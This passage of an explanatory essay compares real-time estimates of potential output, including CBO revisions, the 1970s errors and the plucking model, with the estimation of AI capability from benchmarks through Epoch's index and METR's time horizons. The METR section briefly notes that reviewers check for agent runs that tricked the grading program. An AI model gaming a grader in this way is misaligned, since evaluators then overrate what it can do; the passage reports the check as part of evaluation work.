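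Ramey traced the problem to an assumption about growth. The Blanchard-Quah method estimates departures from a long-run path but not the path's slope. Coibion and colleagues assumed growth of 3.1 percent a year, the average from 1977 to 2007. Actual growth averaged about 2.5 percent over the 30 years to 2018, so the estimated gap fell by about 0.6 points a year, from almost 12 percent above potential in 1988 to 6.6 percent below it in 2018.

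The choice of growth rate explains most of the disagreement with CBO. Ramey calculated that between 2007 and 2017 CBO lowered its estimate of potential output at the end of 2016 by about 12 percent, and that the Blanchard-Quah estimate fell by nearly as much, about 11 percent. But before the recession CBO expected long-run growth of 2.6 percent, half a percentage point less than Coibion and colleagues assumed, and over ten years that difference adds up to about 5 percent of output. With CBO's growth rate, Coibion and colleagues' gap shrinks to about 2 percent.

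In the slides for her discussion of Coibion and colleagues, Ramey re-estimated the model on data going back to the 1940s, so that assumed and actual growth matched. The gap for the second quarter of 2018 was then −0.8 percent, with a natural rate of unemployment of 3.5 percent. Ng estimated a gap of about −2 percent using a trend whose slope can change. Ramey also warned that the growth assumption affects several of the other methods, so their agreement with Blanchard-Quah is weaker support than it looks.

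Later events favour a small gap over a large one. US unemployment fell to 3.5 percent in late 2019 while inflation stayed below the Federal Reserve's 2 percent goal. In 2018, CBO had estimated that the unemployment rate consistent with steady inflation was 4.6 percent. If that rate was really 3.5 percent, Ramey's rule of thumb implies that CBO had underestimated potential output by about 2 percent. This is only a rough check because inflation reacts weakly to slack, but it does not support a figure of 5 to 10 percent.

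### The opposite error in the 1970s

Policymakers have also overestimated potential output. US productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, but it took years for anyone to be sure. Meanwhile, official estimates kept rising too fast, so the economy seemed to have slack that it did not have.

Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, argues that this error helped to cause the high inflation of the decade. Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, described its decisions with a rule of the form

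$$i=\alpha+\beta\pi+\gamma c$$

where $i$ is the interest rate the central bank aims for, $\pi$ is expected inflation and $c$ is the output gap, both as policymakers saw them at the time. A larger $\gamma$ means a stronger reaction to the gap. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the central bank sees a gap of −4 percent when the true gap is zero, it sets the interest rate 2 points too low.

Other economists had blamed the inflation on a small $\beta$. Using data as later revised, Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated that before 1979 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by less than the rise in expected inflation, so borrowing became cheaper in real terms as inflation rose. Orphanides instead used the forecasts policymakers had at the time, from 1966 to 1995. He found that the Federal Reserve reacted strongly to expected inflation both before and after 1979, but reacted less to the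 output gap after 1979.

*Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) also tests a rule for setting interest rates that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, and that many economists thought would have prevented the inflation. It shows that the rule, applied to the data available in the 1970s, would have led to interest rates similar to the actual ones. A better rule would have had little effect while the estimate of potential output was wrong.

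In the late 1990s, economists made the opposite error and estimated potential output too low, this time without a slump. Productivity growth had picked up, and they were again slow to notice the change. CBO made a series of large upward revisions to potential output, and later lowered its estimate of the natural rate of unemployment for 1999 from 5.6 to 4.8 percent.

### How unreliable are real-time estimates?

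These episodes might be exceptions, so it helps to know how often real-time estimates are wrong. *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001) applies eight methods of estimating the output gap to US data. For each quarter from 1966 to 1997, it compares each method's estimate using the data published by then with the same method's estimate using the data available in early 2000. The table shows five of the eight methods.

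| Method | Correlation between real-time and final gap | Share of quarters with opposite signs | Average revision of the gap, in points | Average revision around peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP filter | 0.49 | 41% | +0.3 | +2.4 |
| Straight line | 0.89 | 49% | +4.8 | +5.4 |
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 0.82 | 22% | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| Unobserved components (Watson) | 0.89 | 42% | +2.5 | +2.8 |
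| The same with a Phillips curve (Kuttner) | 0.88 | 49% | +3.6 | +4.4 |

The revisions were about as large as the output gaps. A policymaker using the HP filter would have confused booms with slumps in about two quarters out of five. The straight-line method showed a very deep slump in real time at the trough of the 1975 recession, but later put output for that period roughly at potential.

Revisions to GDP data account for only a small part of this. With the HP filter, they changed the estimated gap by about 0.7 points in a typical quarter, while adding later years of data changed it by 1.6. The end-of-sample problem would remain even if GDP statistics were perfect. The two models that used information about inflation, through a Phillips curve, had more parameters to estimate and did no better than their simpler counterparts.

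A positive revision means that output later looked higher relative to potential than it had at the time. Seven of the eight average revisions were positive, so if the final estimates are right, real-time estimates of potential in this period were usually too high. Orphanides and van Norden attribute the largest revisions to the slowdown in US growth, which methods that assume a constant growth rate were slow to reflect.

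The results in the last column have a different cause. Near the top of a boom, all eight methods underestimated how far output was above potential. They counted part of the boom as a rise in the trend, just as they count part of a slump as a fall in it.

Official estimates were no more stable than the mechanical ones. Revisions to the Federal Reserve staff's estimates of the output gap for the 1980s and early 1990s were typically 2.8 points, while the gap typically varied by 2.4 points. The official estimates of the 1960s and 1970s had even larger errors.

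### The European evidence

In Europe, too, early estimates of potential output were usually higher than later ones. In *How Informative Are Real-Time Output Gap Estimates in Europe?* (2019), IMF economists Kangur, Kirabaeva, Natal and Voigts examined estimates for the euro area from 1994 to 2017. They found that IMF staff typically estimated that there was slack, but later estimates largely removed it. They attributed this mostly to recessions the staff had failed to predict and to overestimates of potential output. Countries where the staff overestimated slack by more also ended up with higher public debt.

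This may only seem to contradict the claim that estimates are too low after a slump, because the later estimates could be wrong. As in the invented slump, a two-sided filter can add a false boom just before a lasting drop in output. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, gave Greece as an example in the discussion of Coibion and colleagues' paper. In real time, economists saw little or no output gap in Greece before its debt crisis. Later estimates showed that output had been far above potential, which made the collapse look less severe. Blanchard suspected that politics played some part in this, along with too much reliance on simple filters.

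The revision alone cannot establish whether Greece was overheating before the crisis, because a filter would have produced much the same revision after any deep and lasting slump. The average European revision may therefore combine two errors, initial estimates of potential that were too high and later estimates that were too low. Published margins of error may not reveal these errors. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* reports that, for the Eurozone, measures of uncertainty can be as unreliable as the estimates they accompany.

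### The plucking model

The errors described so far depend on timing, but estimates of potential output could also be too low all the time if booms and slumps are not symmetric. Milton Friedman suggested in the 1960s that output behaves like a string stretched along the underside of a board, which may slope upward. Now and then something plucks the string downward, and it springs back. The board represents the most the economy can produce given its resources and technology, so output never rises above it.

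If Friedman was right, a trend fitted through average output underestimates potential. Suppose output is at potential in seven years out of ten and 5 percent below it in the other three. The average gap is −1.5 percent, so a method that forces gaps to average zero puts potential about 1.5 percent too low. It then shows a 1.5 percent boom in every normal year and a slump of 3.5 percent instead of 5 in each of the others.

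Friedman's evidence was that deep recessions tend to lead to strong recoveries, but strong recoveries do not lead to deep recessions. In his analogy, the string has further to go back after a hard pluck, but the next pluck is unrelated to the last one. If output fluctuated symmetrically around a trend, big booms should lead to big busts as well.

In *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles*, Stéphane Dupraz, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson found the same pattern in US unemployment and built a model to explain it. In their model, employers readily raise wages when business is good but rarely cut them when it is bad, so good times mostly raise wages rather than employment, and people lose their jobs in bad times. Smoothing out slumps therefore lowers average unemployment, which it could not do if every slump had a matching boom.

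The model fits CBO's finding that output has been below potential on average. It fits less well with CBO's estimate that output was above potential for most of the 1960s, although an economy can temporarily exceed potential output in Okun's sense, unlike Friedman's ceiling. Even without a hard ceiling, output might fall further below potential than it rises above it, which would be enough to put an average trend below potential.

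### Can a slump really lower potential output?

The main reply to the claim of downward bias is hysteresis, the idea that a slump can do lasting damage, for example to skills or research. If it does, official estimates should fall with output. Laurence Ball found in 2014 that in most advanced economies, estimates of potential output had fallen since the Great Recession by a large fraction of the drop in output. This could mean that the slump did enormous damage.

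Coibion and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Most research on interest rate and government spending shocks cannot reject the view that the shocks' effects on output eventually disappear. They also cite David Papell and Ruxandra Prodan, who studied large recessions in several countries and found that output eventually caught up with earlier projections. Their own consumption method allows for hysteresis, because people who expected a permanent loss of income would spend less, and the method would count that as lower potential. The method still found a large gap, but it used the 3.1 percent growth rate that Ramey criticised.

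None of this rules out hysteresis in a slump as long as the one after 2008. Five years of high unemployment might do lasting harm even if an unexpected quarter-point change in interest rates may not. In the discussion of the paper, Mark Gertler compared the Great Recession to financial crises in emerging markets, after which output often stays permanently below its old trend.

CBO had its own reasons for some of the revisions. Wendy Edelberg, who worked there at the time, said that the 2007 forecast had assumed a pickup in hours worked that, in hindsight, was inconsistent with the demographic data. Correcting that assumption accounted for much of the downward revision in the first few years. Later revisions reflected weak investment and then weak productivity growth, either of which could be a result of the slump.

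If there is hysteresis, the lower estimate is right for what the economy can produce this year but may be too low for what it could produce after several years of strong demand. In their policy brief, Coibion and colleagues call this possibility "reverse hysteresis," in which strong demand draws people back to work and encourages investment, and so raises potential output.

### Low estimates that confirm themselves

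In *The Permanent Effects of Fiscal Consolidations* (2018), Antonio Fatás and Lawrence Summers found that the spending cuts and tax increases European governments made in the years after the financial crisis lowered output, and that estimates of potential output then fell too. A low estimate can in turn justify more cuts.

Governments often set targets for the underlying deficit, which is the deficit they would have if output were at potential. In the economy with potential output of 1,000 and actual output of 960, the deficit is 4 percent of GDP. If each point of slack adds half a point to the deficit, the slump accounts for 2 points and the underlying deficit is 2 percent. If economists estimate potential at 980 instead, the slump seems to account for only 1 point, and the underlying deficit becomes 3 percent. A government with a target of 2 percent then has to cut spending or raise taxes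 by 1 percent of GDP. If that lowers output by 1 percent, the next estimate of potential will probably be lower still.

Over time the low estimate comes to look accurate, because output never rises above it. This could happen because the cuts destroy capacity, which is hysteresis, or because the estimate follows output down. Fatás and Summers took the fall in estimated potential as a sign that the loss was permanent. Coibion and colleagues object that this is weak evidence, because estimates of potential fall after any persistent drop in output. Even if they are right, output has still fallen and there is still pressure for more cuts.

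### After the pandemic

The pandemic recession of 2020 was very deep but short. US output was back above its earlier level in 2021, so the slump had little time to pull down a slow-moving average. CBO's growth projections also did not fall. In 2018 Edelberg said CBO expected potential growth to rise to almost 2 percent a year, and in 2026 CBO projected 2.1 percent a year until 2030. After 2008, by contrast, CBO kept lowering its estimates of potential growth for years.

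The leaking-slump explanation predicts this, but so does hysteresis, since people have less time to lose skills in a short slump. The comparison also covers only growth rates, and the level of potential output could have changed even if its growth rate did not. Potential output could also have been overestimated in this period. US inflation rose above 9 percent in mid-2022, after generous government support had raised demand in an economy that could not yet produce as much as before. Anyone who had assumed that capacity was unharmed would have overestimated the slack.

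### Which way the error goes

The analyst in the invented example would make both kinds of error. In a slump of 6 percent, the estimate of potential output is 4.6 percent too low after five years. Suppose instead that there is no slump, but true potential growth slows from 2 to 1 percent and output slows with it. The estimate is then too high, because the analyst keeps adding 2 percent and corrects only part of the mistake each year.

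| After five years | Error in estimated potential | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays 6% below potential | −4.6% | A slump of 1.4% |
| Potential growth slows by 1 point, no slump | +2.3% | A slump of 2.3% |
| Potential growth rises by 1 point, no slump | −2.3% | A boom of 2.3% |
| Output 6% below potential and growth slows by 1 point | −2.3% | A slump of 3.7% |

The first row resembles Coibion and colleagues' account of the years after 2008, the second resembles the 1970s, and the third resembles the late 1990s. In the last row, the two errors partly cancel. The United States after 2008 may have been closest to that case, with both a long slump and slower growth. That would help explain why economists still disagree about how much potential output CBO missed.

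Estimates of potential output can therefore be too low or too high. They are biased towards recent output, so they tend to be too low in a long slump and too high in a long boom. They are also biased towards past growth, so they come out too high when growth slows and too low when it speeds up. Only the asymmetry in the plucking model would make them too low on average over the business cycle, and only for methods that force booms and slumps to cancel out.

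## How is a model's capability estimated from benchmark scores?

GDP is a single series that statisticians measure in the same unit every year, but the benchmarks used to test AI models change. A test that separated the best models in 2023 may be far too easy for those of 2026, so evaluators stop using it, and two models released three years apart may have no test in common. To track capability over time, researchers first have to put the scores on one scale.

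Schools have a similar problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory addresses this by inferring the test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the same results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

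### From capability to score

The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope, $\alpha_b$, determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one can probably do most of the others.

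Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1.

| Capability, $C$ | $\alpha(C-D)$ | Expected score | Failures per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 500 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 119 |
| 3 | 4 | 98.2% | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 99.8% | 2 |

Each unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by $e^2$, or about 7.4. From a score of 50%, the first extra unit raises the score by 38 percentage points, the second by 10 and the third by less than 2.

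Evaluators know the score and want the capability, so they use the equation in reverse. If $p$ is the score as a fraction, then

$$C=D+\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 88 percent on this benchmark gives $1+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.88/0.12)$, or a capability of 2.

Slopes differ considerably between benchmarks. In the current index, the machine-learning test WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI have the same difficulty. But a model's index score must rise by about 35 points for its WeirdML score to go from 20 to 80 percent, and by only about 13 for the same gain on ARC-AGI, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

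### Comparing models that took different tests

The reverse calculation requires the benchmark's difficulty, which nobody knows in advance. Researchers can work it out from the scores of models tested on more than one benchmark.

In an invented example, two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both have a slope of 2, and the difficulty of Easy is set at 1. An old model, Wren, took only Easy and scored 50 percent, so its capability is 1. A new model, Osprey, took only Hard and also scored 50 percent. A third model, Plover, took both, scoring 88 percent on Easy and 12 percent on Hard.

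Plover's score on Easy gives it a capability of 2. Under the equation, its score on Hard puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so Hard has a difficulty of 3. Osprey's capability is therefore also 3, two units above Wren's, although the two models never took the same test. The equation also predicts that Osprey would score 98.2 percent on Easy and Wren would score 1.8 percent on Hard, though nobody has measured either score.

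This example took the slopes as given. To also estimate the slope of Hard, an evaluator needs at least one more model that took both tests, because the slope depends on how much the score changes between two models of different capability. Real scores also contain noise, so linking two tests through a single shared model is unreliable. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

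### The data and the fit

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, nearly all from 2023 or later. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used consistent setups, and the rest came from outside sources, where setups often varied between models.

A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It adjusts them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme.

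The fitted equation explained about 86 percent of the variation in scores. Its typical error was about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to rank models that are far apart but still about half of Heron's 19-point elicitation gap in the earlier example. The equation fit better on benchmarks with more data, explaining on average 71 percent of the variation within benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81 percent within those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

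Each benchmark counts as one item in this calculation, whether it has 50 questions or 16,000. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Classical item response models use the result on every question, but developers rarely publish those results.

Epoch AI has since changed the fitting method, so the index now gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability instead of a single best value. For example, OpenAI's o3 has an index value of 147.1, with a 90 percent interval from 145.3 to 148.5, in Epoch AI's data on the leading models. The index has also grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

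Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts for guessing and for known mistakes in the tests. On a test with four options per question, a score of 25 percent becomes zero. The original version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43 percent of the problems in its three lower tiers. The highest possible score was therefore 57 percent, so a raw score of 40 percent counts as about 70 percent.

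### An arbitrary zero and unit

Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves $C_m-D_b$, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing all slopes by 10 also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The scores in the table above would be the same if the capabilities were 110, 120, 130 and 140, the difficulty were 110 and the slope were 0.2.

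Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit for the scale. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5's estimated capability was 2.65 and that of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1.97. The current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 is about 35 percent higher on the old scale and 15 percent higher on the new one, but these percentages are meaningless because they depend on where zero is set.

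The relative sizes of gaps between models stay the same when the scale's zero and unit change. In the paper's results, o1-mini at high effort was about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and it would still be halfway if every number were multiplied by 10. An index value can also be converted back into benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini at medium effort a value of about 142, and that model scored 78 percent on a mock version of a US high-school mathematics contest and 19 percent on FrontierMath.

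### What happens to the elicitation gap?

A model's fitted capability describes how it performed with the setups that produced its scores. If those setups were weak, the estimate will be too low, and the equation has no term to correct for this.

Epoch AI tries to reduce this problem. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance at different levels of thinking effort, it uses the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Ho and colleagues did this less consistently in the original paper. They took the best score across some settings, but their published list includes particular effort levels, such as "GPT-5-high".

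The highest recorded score may fall short of the capability ceiling, and the fit omits some recorded scores. Ho and colleagues left out results from the many agent scaffolds that developers have built for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps, and a good one can raise the score considerably. Leaving these results out was sensible because evaluators seldom run a specialised scaffold on several benchmarks, and a model tuned for one test would get an unrepresentative capability estimate. But the excluded results would come closest to the ceiling on that test.

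Epoch AI's own tests in the paper also counted only one attempt per problem. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reports the mean score. Averaging reduces noise, but the mean is a poor measure of what a model could do with 16 attempts.

The index also uses a model's best score on each benchmark, even when those scores come from different effort settings. Suppose Heron scores 52 percent on one benchmark and 60 percent on another at low effort, and 71 and 55 percent at high effort, perhaps because it runs out of time on the second test. The index would use 71 and 60, although Heron did not get both scores at either setting. The equation then fits one capability value to all of a model's best scores, so the estimate is higher than some of them imply and lower than others imply. It is closer to an average of the best results than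 to the best possible result.

More data would not solve this. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, Heron's 52 and 71 percent correspond to capabilities about 0.4 units apart. Suppose weak elicitation cost every model 0.4 units on every benchmark. The scores would then follow

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-0.4-D_b)\big)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-(D_b+0.4))\big)$$

The left side describes models that all performed below their ceilings, and the right side describes models at their ceilings on harder tests. Both cases give exactly the same scores, so no number of scores could tell them apart. Even if all the models had performed below their ceilings in this way, the current index would still put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 and every other model where it is now. The published interval would not widen, because it reflects disagreement among the scores, not a loss they all share.

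Losses that are not shared by everyone end up in different places:

| Who loses performance to weak elicitation | Effect on the fit |
|---|---|
| Every model, equally on every benchmark | None that anyone could detect |
| One model, on every benchmark | That model's capability is too low |
| Every model, on one benchmark | That benchmark looks harder than it is |
| One model, on one benchmark | Part becomes error, and part moves the estimates for both |

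In the last case, weak elicitation of one model can even raise the capability estimate of another. Suppose a poor setup had given Plover 5 percent on Hard instead of 12. The estimates of Hard's difficulty and Osprey's capability would then both be about 3.5 instead of 3, although neither Osprey nor its score had changed.

Estimates can be too high because developers can train models to do well on particular tests and choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI accepts that training for particular tests can lead to overestimates, and it tries to limit the effect of selective publication by using its own tests and independent leaderboards. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of both practices by comparing benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with benchmarks they had not. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

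### One ability or several?

A single capability number makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which is mostly true. Epoch AI compared how the same models ranked on 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between those in different fields. Some of this correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, since a new model will beat a very old one at almost anything.

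The variation that the single number misses also has a pattern. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI's analysis of the index's data, finds that one general dimension accounts for about half the variation in scores. Another, weaker dimension, on the edge of statistical significance, separates out models that are good at working through tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that ranked highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

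The analysis offers two explanations for the general dimension. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But a high index value is much weaker evidence that a model will do well on a new kind of task if developers have to work on each ability separately, whereas it is good evidence if one ability lies behind everything.

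Model size could also produce a general dimension. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that when researchers apply the statistical methods of human intelligence testing to language models, the main "ability" they find is often a proxy for size. Methods that predict scores from size, on the other hand, ignore measurement error. Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches by assuming that size helps determine several capabilities, which then determine the scores, with some error.

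Kearns fitted this model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test scores. After accounting for complexity, the model fitted the data better than the methods from intelligence testing did, and the dominant factor that resembled size disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than the methods based on size. Epoch AI deliberately leaves size and computing power out of its index, which lets researchers study afterwards how capability depends on them. But adding size to the index would not recover the elicitation gap, because an AI model's size does not indicate how well someone prompted it.

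A 2026 extension of the Epoch index gives each model four abilities instead of one. In place of $\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$, it uses a weighted sum:

$$a_{b1}\theta_{m1}+a_{b2}\theta_{m2}+a_{b3}\theta_{m3}+a_{b4}\theta_{m4}-d_b$$

Each $\theta$ is one of the model's abilities, each $a$ is the weight that the benchmark gives to that ability, and $d_b$ is the level the weighted sum must reach for a middling score. The researchers interpreted the four abilities as solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and answering the kinds of questions in older benchmarks. This version predicted held-out scores much better than the version with a single ability.

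It also needed stronger assumptions. Only 6 percent of the possible scores were available, and without those assumptions, repeated runs of the same calculation produced different sets of abilities. The researchers got a consistent set only after assuming that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. The second assumption is reasonable, but it builds some progress into the estimates before anyone looks at the scores.

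A simpler option keeps one scale but calculates a separate value for each field. In Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model might have a value of 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low overall value and still be very capable in its own field.

### Are equal steps really equal?

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This claim is stronger than ranking one model above another, and the scores alone cannot support it.

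The estimated gaps in capability between models depend on the S-shaped curve. In the worked example, moving from 50 to 88 percent counts as the same improvement as moving from 88 to 98.2 percent. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, which fitted the data about equally well. On that line, the first improvement is almost four times as large as the second.

This matters less than a single benchmark suggests, because a model near the top of one test is often in the middle of another, where the curve and the line are similar. But even if everyone agreed on the curve, the unit would still be a choice. Write $A=e^{C}$ and $B=e^{D}$, and the original equation becomes

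$$\text{score}=\frac{A^{\alpha}}{A^{\alpha}+B^{\alpha}}$$

This version predicts the same scores, but capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55. Steady progress on the original scale becomes accelerating progress on this one, and no benchmark result could show which scale is right. Other measures of capability involve a similar choice. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests how long the tasks are that AI agents can complete.

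All of these scales rank the models in the same order. That is enough for many purposes, but not for telling whether elicitation gaps are growing. Suppose a later model scores 85 percent on Heron's benchmark and could have reached 95. Its gap is smaller than Heron's in percentage points (10 instead of 19) but larger in units of capability (0.6 instead of 0.4).

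## What happens to the estimate when a model outgrows the test?

Unlike GDP, a benchmark score has a maximum. Near that maximum, a small error in the score becomes a large error in estimated capability. On the earlier benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1, a model of capability 3 fails only about 16 more tasks per 1,000 than a model of capability 4. If 30 of the 1,000 tasks are broken, that is nearly twice the difference between the two models.

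### A hidden test limit

Suppose 3 percent of that benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys and nobody knows it. Even a perfect model then scores only 97 percent, and a model of capability $C$ can expect

$$\text{score}=0.97\,\sigma\big(2(C-1)\big)$$

An evaluator who thinks every question is sound will turn the score into a capability with the usual formula, $1+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

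| True capability | Score if all questions were sound | Actual score | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 85.4% | 1.88 |
| 3 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.50 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 96.8% | 2.70 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 97.0% | 2.73 |

The faulty questions hardly affect the weakest model, but they make the model of capability 4 look like one of capability 2.7. The expected estimate never exceeds 2.74, however good the model is. Each model in the table is one unit better than the one before, yet the estimated gains are 0.91, 0.62, 0.20 and 0.03. The evaluator would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

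Correcting for faulty questions helps only if the evaluator counts them very accurately. If the evaluator thinks 2.8 percent of the questions are faulty, the fourth model's estimate becomes 3.7. At 3.2 percent it becomes 4.9, and at 3.3 percent the model's score exceeds the supposed maximum, so the formula gives no answer. On a benchmark of 200 questions, each question is worth half a percentage point, so scores are too coarse for this correction to work.

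### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures capability by time horizon, the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds with a stated probability. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert, not the time the agent spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes 4 hours and another takes 9, the human time is $\sqrt{4\times 9}=6$ hours. For tasks with no usable attempts, METR relies mostly on an expert's guess. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29 percent in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

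METR then chooses a scaffold for the model on a small set of practice tasks and runs the resulting agent several times on each real task. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the program. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\ln h-\ln t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the model's 50 percent horizon (the value of $t$ at which $p$ is 50 percent) and $\beta$ is the slope. The 80 percent horizon is $h\times(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. With a slope of 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour.

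This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, with $\ln h$ in place of capability and $\ln t$ in place of difficulty. But Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases it on how long tasks take people. This gives METR's scale a familiar unit, time, but it assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI by a corresponding amount.

Even on tasks near its 50 percent horizon, a model often either succeeds on every attempt at a given task or fails on every attempt. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83 percent of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome, whereas independent attempts would have agreed only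 about 60 percent of the time. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, so METR needs many different tasks, including plenty that the model fails, to measure a horizon precisely.

### How the tasks ran out

Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people 8 hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). None took more than 30 hours. The best models reached the new limit within months.

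| Model | Date METR added it | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

The upper ends of the last two intervals, 66 and 55 hours, are far beyond the longest task. METR calculates its intervals by drawing random samples from its tasks and refitting the curve to each one. If a sample leaves out most of the hard tasks, the model succeeds on nearly everything that remains, and the curve falls to 50 percent only at task lengths far beyond those in the data.

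Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She called the benchmark nearly saturated, with few very long tasks and often only guesses at how long those take. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

### Why saturation can push an estimate up

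The faulty answer keys made strong models look weaker than they were. By contrast, an analysis METR published in March 2026 mostly suggests that its own estimates make strong models look stronger than they are.

One of its tests changed Claude Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

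This happens because a single slope has to describe both the easy tasks and the hard ones. The standard curve treats failure on a very easy task as almost impossible, so a few such failures force the fit to choose a shallower slope. A shallower curve is lower on the left and higher on the right. Slopes of about 0.6 and 0.95 roughly reproduce METR's two sets of figures, and they give these chances of success:

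| Human time | Real record (12 h horizon) | Altered record (9 h horizon) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 9% |

The curves almost agree at 4 hours and differ most, in relative terms, on tasks of 30 hours or more, where METR had little or no data to choose between them. For a weaker model, tasks on both sides of the 50 percent point constrain the curve. METR found that the same change substantially lowered the horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the edge of the task set.

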